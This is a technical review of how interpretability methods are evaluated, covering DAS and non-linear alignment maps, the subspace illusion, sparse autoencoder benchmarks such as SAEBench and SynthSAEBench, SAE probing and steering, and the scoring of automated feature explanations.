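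Random source prompts help distinguish the carry from the tens digit. In the earlier example with 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, removing the carry gives 32, but copying the tens digit of 77 would give 72. DAS seems to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 when the source prompts are not random, but Mueller and colleagues report that it fails completely when they are.

DAS still has the highest average over both kinds in Llama-3.1, at 54, followed by DBM at 47 and the full vector at 35. That order is a poor guide to which method best locates the carry, because the successes may come from a different variable. In Gemma-2, all the methods are at chance, so DBM's lead of 33 to 31 over DAS is not meaningful.

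The models may not use a carry at all, or they may encode it in a way that linear methods can't find. The second possibility is a reason to try more flexible maps.

### Gains from non-linear training

Hirlimann and colleagues were the only team in the causal-variable track of BlackboxNLP 2025, and they entered two extensions of DAS. The non-linear version passes the features through a small MLP and a tanh function, which maps each value to between −1 and 1. The "orthogonal" version uses only the tanh. The table gives the results that Arad and colleagues report for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in parentheses.

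| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Order, color questions | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |

The gains on city attributes are large, and the score for those attributes includes isolation. The simpler version does as well as the one with an MLP, so the MLP's extra flexibility adds nothing on these variables. The orthogonal version doesn't improve on DAS for the carry, so this result doesn't support the idea that a slightly richer map would find the carry.

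Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as a strong probe can. They also write that the MLP operates only during training. If the final map is an ordinary rotation, better training could explain the gains, and the warning would apply less directly. Running both versions on an untrained model would help settle this.

### When the map can learn the algorithm

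Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible map between a layer's activations and a new set of coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and map the result back. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm.

Two of the assumptions show roughly why. The first is that different inputs give different hidden vectors. Each vector therefore identifies its input, and a sufficiently complicated map can arrange the coordinates to hold whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. The second is that suitable hidden vectors can produce every possible output, so after a swap, the map back can return a vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs to keep inputs distinct and respond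 to the vector it receives.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. On IOI, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. In an earlier DAS experiment on whether two pairs of objects have the same equality relation, the first layer was easier to align with the tested algorithms than later layers were. Sutter and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps, so a ranking of layers can depend on the map as much as on the network.

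The argument resembles the one for unrestricted probes, which holds that every representation that identifies its input is equally good. The theorem shows that intervening on the model, as causal-variable methods do, isn't enough to avoid this problem when the map is unrestricted, although it had seemed to make these methods safer.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but using them assumes that the model stores its variables in linear subspaces. A linear method will miss any variables stored differently. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. However, they found that simpler maps achieved perfect accuracy on IOI as training progressed, so complexity can still separate trained from untrained models when accuracy can't.

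### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping a single direction can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the variable.

The effect needs two perpendicular directions. The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but can't affect the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Write an activation as (disconnected, dormant), and let the source be $(1, 0)$ and the base $(-1, 0)$. Now swap along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

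$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The dormant value is now 1, although it is 0 on both prompts, so the output changes. Swapping the whole vector gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the output unchanged. One direction inside the component therefore has an effect that the whole component lacks.

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one of these MLPs that seemed to encode the position of a name in IOI, although earlier circuit analysis had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. DAS optimizes the effect of the swap, which a dormant direction can produce.

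Whether this is an illusion is disputed, and Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe an equivalent reading, in which the component has two directions that both carry the variable but normally cancel. In the example, these are the diagonal $(1,1)$ and its perpendicular $(1,-1)$. Every swap would give the same result under both readings, so interchange scores cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues reject the second reading on the fairly strong plausibility argument that it would imply such cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate a feature.

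They don't reject DAS. In the residual stream, they found a direction for the same position information and confirmed its role with further tests of the mechanism. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. This is reassuring for MIB, whose baselines intervene there or on the outputs of attention heads.

### What a score needs to mean something

A comparison should hold constant the kind of map and the number of directions each method may swap, or show the scores for several numbers of directions. MIB lets DAS swap 16 directions for the order variable, an eighth of the residual stream for city attributes, and half of it for the answer variable, so a score of 88 would not be equally impressive on all three.

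Researchers should also run every method on a model with random weights, as in the reset-model control for circuit search. A map that scores almost as well there as on the trained model gives little evidence about what the model learned. This control doesn't guard against the subspace illusion, which can arise in a trained model. To check for the illusion, researchers can compare the selected direction with the whole component, then remove any part of the direction that can't affect later layers and repeat the swap. In the two-dimensional example, only the dormant direction is left, and swapping it has no effect.

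The test data should include new values of the variable as well as new wording. In RAVEL, a linear classifier predicts a verb's past tense with 1.00 accuracy on new templates for familiar verbs and 0.00 on new verbs. The ranking of methods also changes with the split. DBM beats RLAP on new entities (52.2 to 48.8) but loses on new templates (49.8 to 50.9). Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training on some inputs will find one that works on others. Held-out entities therefore make memorization harder, though a flexible map could still learn a general rule that the model doesn't use.

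## Comparing sparse autoencoders across benchmark metrics

SAE latents do no better than neurons on MIB's causal variables. But most comparisons are between SAEs, and the usual score is almost the same quantity that SAE training minimizes.

### The training loss

An SAE converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of latent activations, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$, and reconstructs the original as $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction. Training the standard version minimizes

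$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' activations, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a similar L0.

Newer designs change how the SAE becomes sparse. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, and JumpReLU activates a latent only above a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, such as the first 128 and the first 512, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. This pushes general concepts into the earliest latents.

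The SAE loss doesn't measure whether latents correspond to concepts. *SAEBench* points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still explain nothing. A more realistic failure is absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept needs both latents active on the word "pig". If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", one latent is enough. The second SAE is sparser and can reconstruct just as well, but its mammal latent arbitrarily fails to activate on "pig".

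### SAEBench's metrics

Karvonen and colleagues therefore score each SAE in eight ways.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation (1 = as well as before, 0 = no better than zero ablation) |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe that can read only the $k$ latents most related to a concept |
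| Absorption | How much of a concept other latents carry because the main latent fails to fire fully |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a biased probe |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one class's latents damages only that class's probe |
| Automated interpretation | How well a language model's explanation of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
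| RAVEL | Mean of cause and isolation when selected latents are swapped |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing latents lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions without harming other knowledge |

SCR needs an example. Suppose every professor in the training data is male and every nurse is female. A probe trained to tell the professions apart will partly learn gender. The test ablates the $n$ latents most associated with gender and measures the probe's accuracy on balanced data:

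$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, and a probe trained without the bias gets 95%, the score is 12/25, or 0.48. TPP uses several classes. If ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 4 points on average, the dentist class contributes 0.16.

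### Where reconstruction gives a different order

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order. For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2 2B and an L0 below 100, the ranking on reconstruction, from best to worst, is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka ranks fifth on reconstruction, but at the usual L0 of 40 to 200 it ranks first on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

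Other designs also switch ranks between metrics. Gated SAEs beat p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but do worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs are worst on loss recovered, but with an L0 above 200 they have the best score of all when the probe can read only one latent.

A wide SAE can also rank above a narrow one of the same design on two metrics and below it on two others. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improves reconstruction and automated interpretation in every design, but it worsens absorption and, for most designs, SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide SAEs split concepts into fragments, which would explain why Matryoshka, with its nested groups, mostly avoids these declines.

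Matryoshka often loses its lead above an L0 of 200, and it has no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. The best L0 also depends on the metric. Sparser SAEs tend to score better on automated interpretation, while SAEs with an L0 above 400 do better on TPP and RAVEL.

### How large a difference has to be

Chanin (2026) audited six of these evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. One of them, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing that tunes the probe's regularization by cross-validation. Instead of the original's five datasets, it uses the 113 that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

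Chanin first ran every evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any spread must then come from the metric. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two SAEs with one run each is reliable at the 95% level when it exceeds

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and the $t$ value is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold, to about $2.3s$ with three and $1.5s$ with five. (Chanin's text gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from the formula beside them.)

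The audit includes two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, both trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The scores below are five-run averages, and the thresholds are for single runs on the wider SAE.

| Metric | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
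| Automated interpretation | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The narrower SAE does better on sparse probing, TPP and SCR with ten latents, and the wider one does better on automated interpretation and RAVEL. Five runs of each SAE are enough to confirm these gaps. With one run of each, the 0.034 gap on sparse probing and the apparent reversal within SCR would both fall just short of confirmation.

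The RAVEL score is so stable because changes in its two components, cause and isolation, offset each other. On the wider SAE, the cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their mean is only 0.001. Presumably, when a run happens to swap more latents, its cause score rises by about as much as its isolation score falls.

### Similar SAEs and training luck

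Rerunning a metric with different seeds doesn't measure how much the score depends on randomness in training the SAE. That dependence can be large, since Paulo and Belrose, whom Chanin cites, found that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain the same SAE with a new seed.

Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differ only in how many nested groups each training step uses. Nine checkpoints from each run make it possible to split each metric's variance into three parts.

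| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. It exceeds 20% for only seven of the 34 metrics: four basic measures (three of reconstruction and the fraction of latents that ever fire), sae-probes with $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL. For sparse probing with one latent, a different variant ranks first with each of the three seeds.

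RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulation treats all scores as independent, although checkpoints from the same training run share that run's random variation. If we count training runs instead of checkpoints, the published shares give RAVEL an F-ratio below 3, short of the 4.07 required for significance at the 5% level, while both sae-probes scores stay above 7. RAVEL's ranking of the variants also varies widely across seeds, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for sae-probes.

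Chanin concludes that the suite can't yet guide most decisions about SAE settings. That is fair as practical advice, but a metric that shows no difference between SAEs is flawed only if they actually differ in what it measures. The four variants may reconstruct slightly differently and still have equally good latents.

The metrics also agree much less when the SAEs are similar. For two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs with different sparsities, the mean rank correlation between metrics is 0.44. For the four Matryoshka variants, it is 0.08, and sparse probing with $k=1$ correlates at −0.4 with sparse probing at $k=10$. With only four SAEs to rank, a correlation of −0.4 could easily arise by chance, so it is better read as a lack of agreement than as evidence that the two metrics rank SAEs in opposite orders.

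### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also followed the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs through 1.5 billion training tokens. Most metrics improved, but TPP with 500 latents ablated got worse in all four SAEs, by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens, while TPP with ten latents improved in all four. SCR with ten latents, its standard setting, fell in both BatchTopK SAEs.

According to Chanin, the declines with 500 latents imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which can't be right. But the slopes are measured only after 100 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues found that many metrics are close to their final value by 50 million. A late decline could also be partly real, because continued sparsity pressure might increase absorption. Distinguishing a bad metric from a worsening SAE requires ground truth.

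### SAEs with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a test with a right answer. They generate artificial activations by adding up directions from a list of 16,384, packed into 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can fire only when a more general parent feature does. The SAE sees only the sums, and two scores then compare it with the list:

- GT-MCC pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions.
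- GT-F1 treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

Matryoshka SAEs recover the features best on both scores, with a GT-F1 of up to about 0.88, but they reconstruct poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstruct best but recover features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but recovered features less well, while the other SAEs reconstructed less well. Apparently matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error.

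This is the clearest evidence that ranking SAEs by reconstruction can put the wrong one first. It comes from an idealized setting in which every feature is a straight direction and the SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The order also changes when the features' strengths vary widely, in which case the plain ReLU SAE has the best GT-MCC.

The two ground-truth scores can rank SAEs of the same design but different sparsity in opposite orders, even though the true features are known. As L0 rises from 15 to 45, GT-F1 falls for four of the five designs and peaks at about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka, while GT-MCC stays level or rises slightly. This is because GT-F1 penalizes latents that fire too often, while GT-MCC measures only directions.

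Chanin checked the benchmark metrics by using artificial versions of each task on 35 such SAEs. The table gives the metrics' rank correlations with true recovery, for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them.

| Metric | Latents used | With GT-MCC | With GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
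| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing follows GT-MCC fairly well, but it saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE is over 99% accurate on single features, although GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR looks acceptable with ten latents, but it ranks a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores. TPP with ten latents is unrelated to GT-MCC and does better on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned (0.42), so it probably measures something other than how cleanly an SAE recovers the true features.

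Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranges from −0.10 to 0.90 across altered versions of the artificial data. Each correlation is based on five trained SAEs, so much of the range could be due to chance.

### What a broken SAE scores

Another of Chanin's controls damages a real SAE. One version shuffles the decoder's directions, so each latent fires as before but writes the wrong direction. The other has random weights and the same L0 as the original.

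| Metric | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three metrics never use the decoder, so their scores don't reflect that it is useless. That may not matter for using latents as detectors, but it matters a great deal for steering, which uses the decoder's directions. Random weights also score surprisingly well on these three metrics. SCR and TPP scores do reflect the damage, so they can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, but they may not show which of two working SAEs is better.

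Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and reporting reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL. This removes two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka ranked first in SAEBench. Matryoshka still leads on the other three, though Chanin didn't audit absorption, and it also recovers the artificial features best, so the reversal between reconstruction and latent quality probably holds. These papers aren't fully independent, since Chanin is an author of all three.

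### Probing against simple baselines

Even the best SAE may perform worse than using no SAE. In SAEBench, probes limited to a few inputs are much more accurate when they use SAE latents than when they use the same number of raw residual-stream dimensions. But when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use the whole activation vector, the baselines outperformed the SAEs.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2 9B. For each task, the paper first selected the probe with the best validation score from five standard methods, including logistic regression, and recorded its AUROC on test data. It then added SAE probes to the candidates and selected again. If SAEs add useful information, the second selection should do better on average. An SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, but average test performance fell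 slightly. Some of those SAE probes presumably had the best validation scores by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help more when training data are poor, since their latents are supposed to match concepts already. With small training sets and unbalanced classes, they found no average improvement, although the selection procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. Plain logistic regression also beat SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and it generalized better on most of eight tasks whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language.

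The gap is similar on synthetic data, where logistic regression probes reach an F1 of 0.974 and the best SAE reaches 0.88. The probes had the true labels and a decision threshold tuned for each feature, and the SAEs had neither, so some of the gap comes from the difference in supervision.

SAE probes still have the advantage that a person can look up what their latents respond to. But they worked best with the highest L0 and with 128 latents instead of 16, which makes them harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find spurious correlations and faulty datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

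### Steering depends on which latent is chosen

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared SAE latents with simpler ways to do this. According to Chanin's summary, it found that SAEs steer worse than a plain prompt, and worse than steering with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

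That result depends on how one picks the latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad and colleagues, scores two roles that a latent can have, using the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent is amplified. Latents with high output scores steer significantly better, while those with high input scores are relatively ineffective, even when they look relevant to the concept.

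A latent that fires on every mention of Paris may therefore do little to make the model write about Paris. Choosing latents by what activates them, as most automated explanations lead researchers to do, would then make SAEs look worse at steering than they are. The experiments cover only Gemma-2 models and steer with one latent at a time.

Two 2026 papers support the point about selection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) select and label latents with a supervised procedure and come close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. They call their work a partial rebuttal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that latents whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbors to the selection can improve on taking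 only the latents whose activity correlates best with the target behavior.

Both remedies reintroduce supervision. Jørgensen and Hansen show that an SAE's dictionary contains directions that steer well, which AxBench's results had called into question. They don't show that an SAE can find those directions without labels, and someone who has labels can also compute a difference in means. A fair comparison would give both methods the same labeled examples and count the choice of latent as part of the SAE method.

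## Comparing automated explanations of features

To choose a latent for steering or any other use, researchers need to know what it responds to. An SAE can have millions of latents, so language models write the explanations and other language models grade them. Researchers use the grades to compare explanations, the models that write them, and whole SAEs. There are at least six ways to compute a grade, and they often rank the same explanations differently.

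### From activating texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. They then gave it only the explanation and a set of test texts, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. The test texts are usually a mix of random texts and those that activate the neuron most.

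Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs, with Llama-3.1 70B writing each explanation from 40 short texts. A latent is inactive on almost all text, so they argue that a good explanation should above all separate activating texts from the rest. They added five scores:

- Detection: a language model reads the explanation and several texts, and answers which of the texts activate the latent.
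- Fuzzing: some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model answers whether the highlighted tokens fit the explanation. In activating texts the highlights mark tokens on which the latent fired.
- Embedding: a small model turns the explanation and each text into vectors. The score is the AUROC of their cosine similarity for telling activating texts from others.
- Surprisal: for each text $x$, a language model computes $\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$, where $z$ is the explanation and $\tilde z$ is a fixed filler sentence. The score is again an AUROC, since a good explanation should make activating texts easier to predict.
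- Intervention: the researchers amplify the latent while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the explanation becomes given the resulting text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the latent amplified}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention makes any latent easy to describe, because the model then produces much the same output regardless of the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed intervention strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the intervention.

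### A broad explanation and a narrow one

Take an invented feature that fires on the word "to" after "want" or "need". One explanation is too broad ("the word 'to'") and the other is too narrow ("the word 'to' after 'want'"). The test has ten activating texts, six with "want to" and four with "need to". It also has ten other texts, six of which contain "to" in phrases such as "went to Paris". For fuzzing, the highlights in these other texts fall on random words, none of which is "to". If the scorer applies each explanation literally, it gets these counts right:

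| | Activating texts | Other texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, broad | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Detection, narrow | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Fuzzing, broad | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Fuzzing, narrow | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

The narrow explanation ranks first under detection, but the broad one ranks first under fuzzing. In detection, the scorer has to judge the whole text, so the broad explanation leads it to wrongly accept "went to Paris". In fuzzing, a scorer using the same explanation can reject the text because the highlighted word is "Paris" or "went".

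In a blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' software, describes explanations that are too broad as having low precision and those that are too narrow as having low recall. The group considers simulation biased towards recall.

The reversal also depends on "to" being a common word. If the feature fired on "pelican" only in certain phrases, ten random texts would probably not contain the word, and the broad explanation would score higher on detection as well. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of their data, so random texts can't show whether a latent responds to a word or only to that word in a particular context. They suggest looking for harder test cases among texts that activate similar latents.

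### Where the scores part

Paulo and colleagues computed five of the scores for 800 explanations of latents in Gemma-2 9B. These are the rank correlations:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation depend on individual tokens, while embedding and surprisal depend on whole texts. Detection correlates fairly well with fuzzing, embedding and surprisal. In Paulo and colleagues' table, simulation correlates least with the other scores, with an average correlation of 0.41, although their text says this of surprisal, which averages 0.47.

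Some explanations do very well on one score and badly on another. One latent fires on web addresses with query parameters, and its explanation scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only has to check whether the highlighted text is part of a link. In simulation, it has to predict which part of the link activates the latent, which the explanation doesn't specify.

Embedding and simulation scoring rank two other explanations in opposite orders. The first, which describes verbs, prepositions and adverbs that indicate movement or progression, scores 0.74 on embedding because most of the activating texts mention motion, but only 0.04 on simulation because the simulator picks the wrong tokens. In one text it picked "waited" and missed "to close down". The second explanation, about conjunctions and logical operators, scores 0.43 on embedding and 0.73 on simulation.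 The simulator correctly picks out "plus", but a sentence about installation costs that contains "plus" isn't close in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

The choice of score can also change which way of writing explanations looks best. Paulo and colleagues varied the texts given to the explainer and report these median scores on a test set of about 500 latents:

| Explanation written from | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
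|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Texts from every activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations generated from top-activating texts rank last on fuzzing and detection but first on embedding. These explanations tend to be concise and specific, which may make them easier to match by similarity.

Whether the top texts or a wider sample produces the better explanation depends on the latent. For one latent, the explanation from the top texts was about buffers and missed "buff" and "Buffy". It scored 0.80 on fuzzing, while the explanation from the wider sample scored 0.95. For a latent about food, the wider sample produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, while the explanation from the top texts scored 0.89.

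The ranking of people and language models as explainers also changes with the scoring metric. On fuzzing, human explanations have a median score of 0.75, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.75) and Llama-3.1 70B (0.76). On simulation, human explanations score highest at 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama. The human results cover only 100 latents, but the simulation gap is large compared with the spread of the scores.

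To check the scoring methods against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well explanations of 81 latents fitted particular texts. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. This is good evidence against relying on surprisal or embedding alone. It is weaker evidence for preferring fuzzing to detection, because the top rating required the explanation to describe which tokens were active, and fuzzing tests nearly the same thing.

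### How much the pipeline contributes

Reseeding SAEBench's automated interpretation score changes it only slightly, but other choices in a pipeline can matter much more. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four of them one at a time:

- the corpus (two collections of general web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of ten activating texts (five draws)
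- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

For comparison, the study also varied the SAE's design (ReLU, BatchTopK or Matryoshka). It aimed for about 250 latents per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, it used purity, which measures whether the latent fires most strongly on texts that match the explanation. The table gives the percentage of variance due to each source for Pythia-160M.

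| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

In Apertus-8B, the SAE's design accounts for 15% of the variation in detection scores and at most 3% in the other scores. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect their pipelines rather than their SAEs.

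The conclusion is probably right, but the percentages seem to be shares of the variance from these five sources, not of all the variance in scores. Each row adds up to about 100, which leaves nothing for differences between latents, although the statistical model has a term for them. Some of the corpus effect may also be legitimate, since a latent can respond to something that occurs mainly in code.

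The draw affects simulation scores by a suspiciously large amount. In Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores for the five draws are 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, while the average detection scores stay between 0.61 and 0.63. If the draws were random and independent for each of the roughly 240 latents, the simulation average should move by only about 0.02. The draws probably differed in some systematic way, which would inflate the 50% share.

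Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring latents from each draw. On simulation, detection and purity, these sets overlapped about as much as random sets would, or less. A shift that raised or lowered every score equally couldn't cause this, because it would leave the order unchanged. For one latent, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while its detection score stayed at 0.65. The texts used for scoring must have caused the variation in the simulation score.

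Average scores over many latents can be stable even when the ranking of individual latents isn't. Detection scoring may therefore be reliable enough to compare two SAEs on one corpus but still be a poor way to pick the ten most interpretable latents.

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable because rewording an explanation changes which latents score well. They measure reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. When explanations are reworded in Pythia-160M, this correlation is 0.86 for simulation, 0.82 for detection and 0.24 for fuzzing. However, their average fuzzing scores in that model are mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5, so there are few stable differences between latents to measure. Paulo and colleagues' version of fuzzing, with a median score near 0.76, may be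 more reliable.

The ranking of SAE designs also changes between scores. In Pythia-160M, Matryoshka is 0.44 standard deviations below the plain ReLU SAE on simulation, 0.10 below it on purity and level with it on fuzzing. One draw can move the average simulation score by several tenths, so several draws are necessary before relying on the simulation result.

### Good scores without an explanation

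The way a pipeline builds its test items can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents. The site crops each activating text around the token with the highest activation, and that token is exactly in the centre 91% of the time. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is highlighted has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

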